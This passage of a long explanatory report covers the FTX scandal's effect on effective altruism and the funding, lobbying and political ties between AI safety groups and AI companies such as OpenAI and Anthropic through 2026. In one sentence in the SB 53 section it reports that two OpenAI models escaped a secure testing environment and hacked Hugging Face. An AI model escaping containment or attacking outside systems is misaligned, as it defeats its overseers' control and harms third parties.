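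The bankruptcy estate sought to recover money that Bankman-Fried had given away. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed CEA and several other groups, repaid $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It announced at the same time that it would split into independent organisations, partly because the crisis had exposed the drawbacks of keeping so many projects in one organisation. The estate also recovered $14 million in political donations, including $6 million from the main outside group supporting House Democrats, according to Digital Money Box's *FTX Debt Recovery Efforts Yield $14 Million in Reclaimed Political Donations*.

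FTX's customers benefited from one investment linked to the movement's interests, a stake in the AI developer Anthropic. The FTX estate sold the stake for more than $880 million (Fortune, 2025).

Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, avoided most of this trouble. The Future Fund had offered it $7.5 million, but the organisation's trustees turned the money down after due diligence. It therefore had nothing to repay, and its budget did not depend on FTX.

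### Who had been warned

After the collapse, MacAskill said that Bankman-Fried had deceived him, but TIME reported that he and other leaders in effective altruism had been warned years earlier. In April 2018, four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried, accusing him in a planning document of "misreporting numbers" and lying for his own gain. When he refused to resign, they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. At least three people warned MacAskill about him in 2018 and 2019. Mac Aulay and others also warned Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

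Parts of TIME's account come from anonymous sources and from people close to Mac Aulay, whom some leaders distrusted for other reasons. But its reporters also reviewed emails from the period, including one in which a senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor". MacAskill declined to answer TIME's questions while an independent investigation was under way.

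None of the people who gave the warnings foresaw a fraud on this scale, and prosecutors dated its start to 2019, after most of them had left the firm. Leaders could not have known that customers' money would go missing, but they had reason to be careful about promoting Bankman-Fried. He left CEA's board in 2019, yet in 2022 MacAskill was still recommending him to Elon Musk as a possible partner in buying Twitter, and answered "Very much so!" when Musk asked whether he vouched for him.

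The movement had already had a lesson about crypto donors. Ben Delo, a founder of the trading platform BitMEX, had given to effective altruist groups before US prosecutors charged him in 2020 with failing to guard against money laundering. He later pleaded guilty. In tweets quoted in Kahn's article, a former CEA employee said that MacAskill then stopped mentioning Delo but continued to talk up Bankman-Fried.

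Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of documents and messages. According to Effective Ventures, they found no sign that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. The charity published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. The published finding clears its staff of a serious charge, but it doesn't address the different charge made by TIME's sources, that leaders had ignored evidence of dishonesty.

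Britain's charity regulator also investigated and concluded that the trustees of Effective Ventures had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's funds, according to CryptoNewz's *FTX-Funded Charity Effective Ventures Acted ‘Diligently’ Protecting Funds*. That conclusion covers their actions after FTX collapsed, not their earlier decision to trust their donor.

### What the public noticed

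Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so they could not hold the scandal against it. In April 2022, seven months before FTX failed, Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* surveyed 6,130 people, weighted to represent the US population. About 19% said they had heard of the term, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks of whether they really had. The checks matter because people often claim to recognise plausible phrases they have never heard. In a later survey, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

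Awareness of effective altruism hardly changed after FTX collapsed. It was about 3% in an October 2023 survey, after similar checks. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities, which is close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults and estimated that 1% to 2% had actually heard of effective altruism. Far more had heard of Bankman-Fried (20%) and FTX (16%), so most of those who knew about the scandal probably saw it as a crypto story.

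Among the few who knew the movement, between 65% and 70% viewed it favourably. But those who had also heard of FTX rated it 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. In the survey's 2024 round, described in *Pulse 2024*, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining what effective altruism was. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of those who disliked it.

These groups are tiny, since one or two per cent of 5,600 people is roughly 55 to 110 respondents, and the researchers never interviewed the same people before and after the collapse. Someone who follows the news closely might know about FTX and also have other reasons to dislike the movement. Still, the gap is large enough, and the comments explicit enough, to suggest that the scandal hurt effective altruism's reputation among people who connected the two.

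The movement's ideas remained fairly popular when described to people who had not heard of effective altruism. After reading a short description that did not mention FTX, 57% of them responded positively and 7% negatively. The positive share had fallen slightly since 2024, most of all among Republicans. FTX is an unlikely cause, since fewer people remembered it by then.

### What members thought

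Members reacted more strongly than the public. The same research group added questions about FTX to its survey of the movement in December 2022, and 1,312 people answered them. On a ten-point scale, respondents recalled being about half a point more satisfied with the community before the crisis than after it. About 31% had lost substantial trust in the community's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with effective altruism.

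The crisis had left 58% of respondents with concerns about the organisations that run the movement, but only 25% with concerns about its principles. People who prioritised causes such as global poverty were more worried than those who favoured the long-term causes that Bankman-Fried had mostly funded.

A smaller follow-up survey of 398 people, in December 2023 and January 2024, found that trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had slipped further. Nearly a third of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while continuing to promote the movement's ideas or projects. Of those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% called FTX a very important reason, while others complained about the movement's leadership, its lack of diversity or its focus on AI.

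| Survey of members | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all responses | 7.16 |
| 2022, responses after the collapse | 6.99 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

By the 2024 survey, satisfaction was not statistically different from its 2020 level. All these averages leave out people who quit, so they probably understate the damage. The surveys also drew on somewhat different groups, and the 2023–24 follow-up relied partly on people who had agreed to be emailed or had seen an online post.

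By CEA's own count, engagement with its programmes also fell moderately during 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in 2025, more than double CEA's target. Pearl (2026), in *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*, repeated the Financial Times' explanation that successful investments in AI had revived the movement. If so, new money contributed as much to the recovery as forgiveness did.

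### Journalists and politicians

The movement's small public profile gave it only limited protection, because journalists and officials are much more likely than the average voter to have heard of it. Politicians reacted to Bankman-Fried himself almost at once, and most of the campaigns he had given to directly told CBS News that they had passed the money to charity or planned to. This cost them little, since the gifts were only $2,900 to $5,800 each. The House Democrats' outside group gave up its $6 million only in a later settlement with the estate.

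Nearly four years after FTX collapsed, writers were still using Bankman-Fried to attack effective altruism and the AI companies they associated with it. Strom (2026) titled an opinion piece *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. The word "financial" has some basis because FTX had held a stake in Anthropic, although its estate had sold the stake by then. Also from the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) appeared in Fortune with a photograph of Bankman-Fried.

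It is harder to say whether the scandal changed what policymakers did. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration attacked effective altruism in 2026 for promoting AI "doom". The administration opposed the movement's views on AI, so it had reason to attack whether or not FTX had failed. Bankman-Fried made the attack easier because critics could mention a convicted fraudster instead of arguing about AI.

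### A donor from inside the movement

A company that pays for a project can embarrass a group without casting doubt on the group's ideas. Nobody thought the Nature Conservancy's approach to protecting land had caused the Deepwater Horizon explosion. But Bankman-Fried had chosen his career on the effective altruism movement's advice, so people could reasonably ask whether its ideas had contributed to the fraud. Moskovitz tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that both possibilities were bad.

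MacAskill replied that he and other leading figures had long warned against harming people for a greater good. Kahn noticed that these warnings relied partly on the bad publicity such harm would bring, an odd argument against stealing. One fraudster is weak evidence about a doctrine that many people have followed honestly. But the question of whether the doctrine contributed to the fraud still damaged the movement, and returning Bankman-Fried's donations could not answer it.

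The movement had also helped to make Bankman-Fried respectable. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," MacAskill wrote. Some of the later criticism was therefore about what leaders had done, especially those who had heard the warnings, and only part of it was about the movement's association with him.

The usual safeguards do little when the tie is a shared label. EDF could stop McDonald's from using its name in marketing without permission, but Bankman-Fried didn't need permission to call himself an effective altruist, so he shared that label even with groups that had refused his money or never been offered any.

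People from Bankman-Fried's companies have continued to cause trouble for the movement. In September 2026 Manifund, a philanthropic organisation associated with effective altruism, hired Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda, after her release from prison. Manifund was in a dispute with FTX over $1.5 million at the time. Manifund's chief executive had wondered whether the appointment could "blow up quite badly", and Toon (2026) reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that it had.

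## AI safety groups and AI companies up to 2025

AI safety groups are non-profits that try to reduce severe risks from advanced AI through research, advice or campaigning. Effective altruists paid for much of their early work, and some of the same people also helped to found, finance and staff frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models. AI safety groups were therefore often dealing with companies that their own colleagues and donors had helped to start, whereas environmental groups began working with BP decades after it went into business.

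### Shared origins

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, before co-founding DeepMind in London in 2010. His co-founder Demis Hassabis later said he had always imagined pausing as superintelligence came close, so that scientists could study the systems in detail. In a 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers under cautious leaders, so that nobody would need to race. Google bought the company in 2014.

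In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for grants to AI safety researchers. At the end of that year he, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI as a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. Alexander thinks its creation probably started the race with DeepMind that safety advocates had feared.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a say in how OpenAI was run. In March 2017 it announced a three-year, $30 million grant that gave its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who also advised the foundation. In a later interview, quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial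 early time. He acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had done the world more harm than good.

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which they presented as a more safety-conscious company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety work, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic also listed Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, among the investors. A second round raised $580 million, most of it from effective altruists and like-minded investors, including Sam Bankman-Fried.

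Alexander compared the result to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to the same social circle. In most of the older cases, a movement wanted money from a company. Here the movement's donors had funded the companies, hoping that cautious people would develop powerful AI first. The donors gained some influence over companies that later became very powerful, but also helped speed up the technology that worried them.

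### Ties that remained

By 2022, two of the largest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander thought they did good work, with generous funding and access to the latest models. He feared that safety advocates would lose this funding and access, as well as the goodwill of AI researchers, if they campaigned against the companies.

That access depended on the companies' priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. According to the forum post that quotes Karnofsky, this was less impressive than it sounded, because the amount used to train leading models had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 supply would be less than 0.1% of its 2027 supply. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, moved to Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the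 company the following year.

Investments have become a much bigger tie between AI safety groups and AI companies than grants. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). A donor who kept an early stake could therefore have far more to give to safety groups, but also far more to lose from a law that slowed Anthropic. Such a donor might also gain from a law that burdened Anthropic's rivals. This does not show that any donor has let an investment affect a grant, but it makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

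### The 2023 extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. So did hundreds of academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

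The executives' signatures can be read as an admission against interest. People tend to believe a statement that could hurt the person making it, and few company heads volunteer that their product might kill everyone. Cigarette makers, for example, denied for decades that smoking was deadly. The scientists' signatures support this reading, because many of the scientists had no AI company to promote.

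Critics saw the statement as a bid for publicity and favourable rules. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which can attract investors, and its makers can present themselves as the only people able to control it. Kayser-Bril (2026) argued in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of extinction also distracted from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that politicians were already discussing. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's wording in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had agreed to in the United States. A few months later, by Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

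That sequence does not show that the statement caused the weakening, since European companies were also lobbying against the Act. One of them, the French start-up Mistral, wanted an exemption. Kayser-Bril also points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign that the AI companies' strategy was unusual, but it could equally suggest that some of the executives meant what they said.

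Both readings can be partly true, since an executive may sincerely fear a technology and also notice that saying so is good for business. The statement asked for no particular law, so its signatories gave up little by signing it. Their response to binding rules is better evidence of what they wanted.

### How companies influence AI policy

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues at RAND and Harvard held 17 interviews about how the industry was trying to shape AI policy for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They spoke with current and former congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank researchers, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They counted industry influence as regulatory capture only if the resulting policy harmed the public interest, so persuading officials to adopt a good policy did not qualify.

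The table gives the channels of influence that interviewees named most often.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would let China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding labs and supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details of the data used to train a model |
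| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside experts as out of date |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. They mainly feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the form of capture that politicians later accused Anthropic of pursuing, in which companies use regulation to hold back competitors. One of the three thought developers did not yet have this aim because they had not turned AI into a successful business. That reason had become less convincing by August 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year.

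A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues also reported that many companies supported regulation in public but supported it much less in private. This makes the 2023 statement weaker evidence of what its corporate signatories would accept.

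Academic capture matters for safety groups because many of their experts have worked in or with the industry. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of strong critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Another interviewee said companies often support people who already sincerely hold views that suit the companies, as Coca-Cola could have done with its exercise scientists.

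The counts measure what 17 selected experts considered important, not how well each channel works. The researchers showed interviewees a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. RAND has received money from Open Philanthropy, so the study was linked to the network of AI safety donors.

### Paying for staff in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid their salaries. Critics worried that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to distant catastrophes. They also thought that strict licensing could help OpenAI and Anthropic, companies to which Open Philanthropy's leaders had ties. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the programme pushed a policy agenda.

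That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also paying for congressional staff who worked on AI. Congress has few technical experts of its own, and one of Wei's interviewees said some government posts exist only if an outsider funds them. The former congressional staffer thought technical advisers sometimes made an office less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. If so, fellows funded by people worried about extinction might have moderated some offices' plans, though the effect probably depended on the fellow.

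Lawmakers showed little sign of thinking worse of the fellows because of who paid them. Their offices had agreed to host the fellows and got free expertise. But the reports gave opponents of AI regulation a lasting argument that many seemingly independent experts were part of a network with a few rich funders. Congress had also passed no broad law on frontier AI safety by the end of 2025, so if the fellows were meant to deliver one, they had not succeeded.

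### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of the companies' support for regulation. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue those that failed to do so. Encode, a small non-profit, says it played a key role in developing the bill, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

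Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required disclosure. Companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Companies must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
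|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Lobbied for exemptions, but denies opposing it |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Did not endorse it |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported it | Did not endorse it |

Musk's support for SB 1047 was consistent with his long-standing calls for AI regulation, although the bill would also have applied to his own company, xAI. His support didn't save the bill, and he was unlikely to have much influence with a Democratic governor because he was campaigning for Donald Trump by then. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), some venture capital firms opposed to the bill spread a false rumour that it would send start-up founders to jail.

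SB 53 became law although only one major AI company supported it, so it did not need the backing of the whole industry. The content of the bill probably mattered more. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. SB 53 required less of companies and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), developed from a report by scholars the state had asked for guidance. Newsom could sign it without appearing to side with Anthropic or the safety groups.

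In a letter to Newsom's office, OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant with the bill if they had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had only commented on how to harmonise the bill with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Letting a company satisfy one law by complying with another can fairly be called harmonisation, but some of those agreements were voluntary, so the change would have made the law considerably weaker.

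In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53, the state's AI safety law, stricter. The month before, two of its models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, and to strengthen their security. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if they came to apply more widely, but that they might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that "early-stage teams" often could not absorb the costs of such rules.

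### The accusation against Anthropic

Suspicion of companies that asked for rules had been growing in the Trump administration since early 2025. In a February speech in Paris, Vice President JD Vance suggested that such companies might simply want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. On October 14, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fears for the technology. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", as quoted by Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

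Safety groups soon came under attack too. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. According to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), he said the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. He made little allowance for groups that supported SB 53 for their own reasons and had never taken Anthropic's money.

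Amodei replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post, Amodei answered that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed leading companies and helped smaller ones.

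The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic used SB 53 to keep start-ups out, but it does not rule out the motive that Wei's former congressional staffer described. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so the law required little that the company was not already doing. But OpenAI and Google had published similar policies, which limited any advantage over them. Zeff said that a really sophisticated strategy would probably not involve antagonizing the federal government.

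Some of the people arguing about Anthropic's motives had interests of their own. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" while disclosing that his venture capital firm had invested in it. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had opposed SB 1047. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2024 that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests.

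The administration's view did not persuade Congress. In July 2025, after Vance's speech but before Sacks's post, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic and many safety groups had opposed the ban, but so had state officials and child-safety campaigners, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators regarded Anthropic. But it shows that siding with Anthropic had not made the safety groups' position unacceptable to Republicans.

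### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that safety groups had ties to Musk, which the groups denied. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company, arguing that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. Encode filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode, which had three full-time employees, also received one.

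OpenAI asked about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk, and demanded Calvin's private communications about SB 53. By October at least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the San Francisco Foundation, which had objected to OpenAI's handling of charitable assets. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said no.

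Kwon defended the subpoenas as a normal part of the lawsuit. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that he said Encode had taken Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial competitor. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to it and had not been behind SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

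OpenAI had some reason to ask safety groups about Musk, who had offered $97.4 billion to buy the company and had funded AI safety research ten years earlier. But the groups had their own reason to support his challenge to OpenAI's planned restructuring. Mowshowitz (2025) argued in *OpenAI #15* that the restructuring would take away much of the non-profit parent's control over the company, which safety groups would have opposed whoever was suing. Like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, they and Musk wanted the same outcome for different reasons. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety non-profit that was not subpoenaed, told Zeff that much of the movement was also very critical of safety at xAI, Musk's AI company.

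The demand for messages about SB 53 is harder to justify, since Musk's lawsuit was not about that bill. In late August, a magistrate judge had also blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer and any part Meta played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", at what he called a possible risk to his career.

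The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed the month after Calvin received his. Calvin had kept quiet until then because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. Other groups became more cautious, and many of the non-profit leaders Zeff contacted that October would speak only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. Encode told OpenAI that it would not hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it, and Calvin said he had not heard back. Musk's lawsuit later failed at trial because he had filed it too late.

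## AI companies' political money and safety groups in 2026

Many of the safety groups that supported California's SB 53 in 2025 had never taken money from Anthropic. In 2026 the company became a major donor to political advocacy for AI regulation, while OpenAI's president and several venture capitalists funded a campaign for lighter rules. Anthropic's money helped safety campaigners compete in that year's congressional elections, but it also gave their opponents a real financial tie to attack.

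### Who paid whom

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

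Public First appeared a few months later to counter it. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger oversight of AI. It has three linked super PACs, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one working with both parties. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Reuters reported in July that Anthropic had given another $20 million. Filings that month also showed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million of his own money (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

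| Network | Largest known donors | Money raised, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, $75 million together | More than $140 million by April 2026, including affiliates |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, $40 million | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |

The first figure comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and the second from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By the end of June, Anthropic had made only its first gift, which was a quarter of Public First Action's money. The second gift raised Anthropic's share to at most 40%. The Sierra Club relied much less on Chesapeake for money, while Derek Yach's foundation relied entirely on Philip Morris International.

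Innovation Council Action, a second group on the industry's side, pledged to spend about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Little of that seems to have reached congressional races as advertising. By November 6, the super PACs on the industry's side had together reported spending $27.9 million for or against candidates, compared with $44.4 million by those that favoured regulation, according to a tracker of federal filings cited by Gage (2026, *The AI Factions*). Another tracker, which counts the groups differently, put the combined total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

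The side campaigning for regulation therefore spent more on candidates, although Leading the Future had started earlier and said it had raised more. Part of the gap came from Leading the Future's caution after the primaries. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that Brockman also withdrew a promised second gift of $25 million to the group, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

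OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a New York candidate whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat, and to groups supporting him. By contrast, Anthropic's employees gave in line with their chief executive, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). Technology workers also backed Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that had raised $11.7 million by October to support stricter regulation.

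These gifts make it misleading to treat a company and its employees as a single donor. A safety group that accepts money from an OpenAI researcher may be helping that researcher oppose the company's president. Critics can still call the donation AI industry money, and the researcher may own shares in the company.

### What donors had to disclose

A US super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) non-profit, which may do some election work without naming its donors. When such a non-profit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the non-profit but not the non-profit's own donors. Anthropic announced its own gifts, and Brad Carson, one of Public First's leaders, said that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also donated.

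According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic also stipulated that Public First Action could not spend the company's money on elections. The money was for educating the public about AI policy. This only partly separates Anthropic from the choice of candidates, because a non-profit that can pay for its educational work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donations on elections.

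The restriction also did not reveal who was paying for the network's election advertisements. In May, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that nobody had publicly identified who funded the $3.48 million that Public First's super PACs had spent by then. Two of those super PACs later reported receipts of $15.4 million for the one supporting Democrats and $7.9 million for the one supporting Republicans, according to Citation Needed, the newsletter that compiles the second tracker.

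Federal filings name Leading the Future's main donors, but the network was accused of hiding where its money went. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) noted that Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions about its spending.

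Secrecy is more awkward for Public First than for its opponents, because transparency from AI companies is one of its main demands. The Sierra Club's experience suggests that a donation does more damage if it is hidden and supporters find out later. Anthropic avoided the worst of this by announcing its gifts, but Public First Action could still face it over a donor it has not named.

The Citation Needed tracker also shows how a donor can change how outsiders classify a group. It describes Public First's two partisan super PACs as supporting "pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates", the category it uses for the industry's own lobby. Molly White, who runs the tracker, knows that the networks disagree. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), she referred to an "Anthropic-backed, self-described 'AI safety' faction of AI money". Sorting by donor is reasonable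 in a tracker of industry influence, but a reader who saw only the label would misunderstand what Public First's candidates had promised to do.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The largest battle was over the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Pro-safety super PACs spent about $19 million supporting him, including about $15 million from Public First, though estimates vary.

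Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores, whom Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat.

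Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, thought the attack had helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The attack probably raised Bores's profile, but $19 million of support would have too, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

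The money on both sides also annoyed the winner, Lasher. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies who've taken such an unusual interest" in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". This is the clearest case of a lawmaker citing AI companies' money as a reason to discount their advice.

Lasher's remark was aimed at the companies, and he did not reject the safety groups' policies. He also risked little by making it, since neither company's allies had spent heavily to elect him. But although he supports regulation, he gave Anthropic, whose money had gone to advocates of regulation, no more credit than the company whose president had paid to oppose them.

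He also simplified who had paid. Anthropic had barred Public First Action from spending its gift on elections, and Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president and investors. These distinctions matter in a filing, but they are hard to explain to voters who have seen the advertisements for weeks.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work for Google, thought the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect attacks if they regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to expect help. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in effective altruism, told Curi that he started donating because he feared politicians would otherwise keep quiet about AI.

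The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The Flood* that the contest had made AI a topic candidates wanted to avoid, and that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a position. He named none of these leaders or candidates, so his account is hard to check. If he is right, the safety donors' spending helped cause the silence that Eliosoff wanted to prevent.

### The November results

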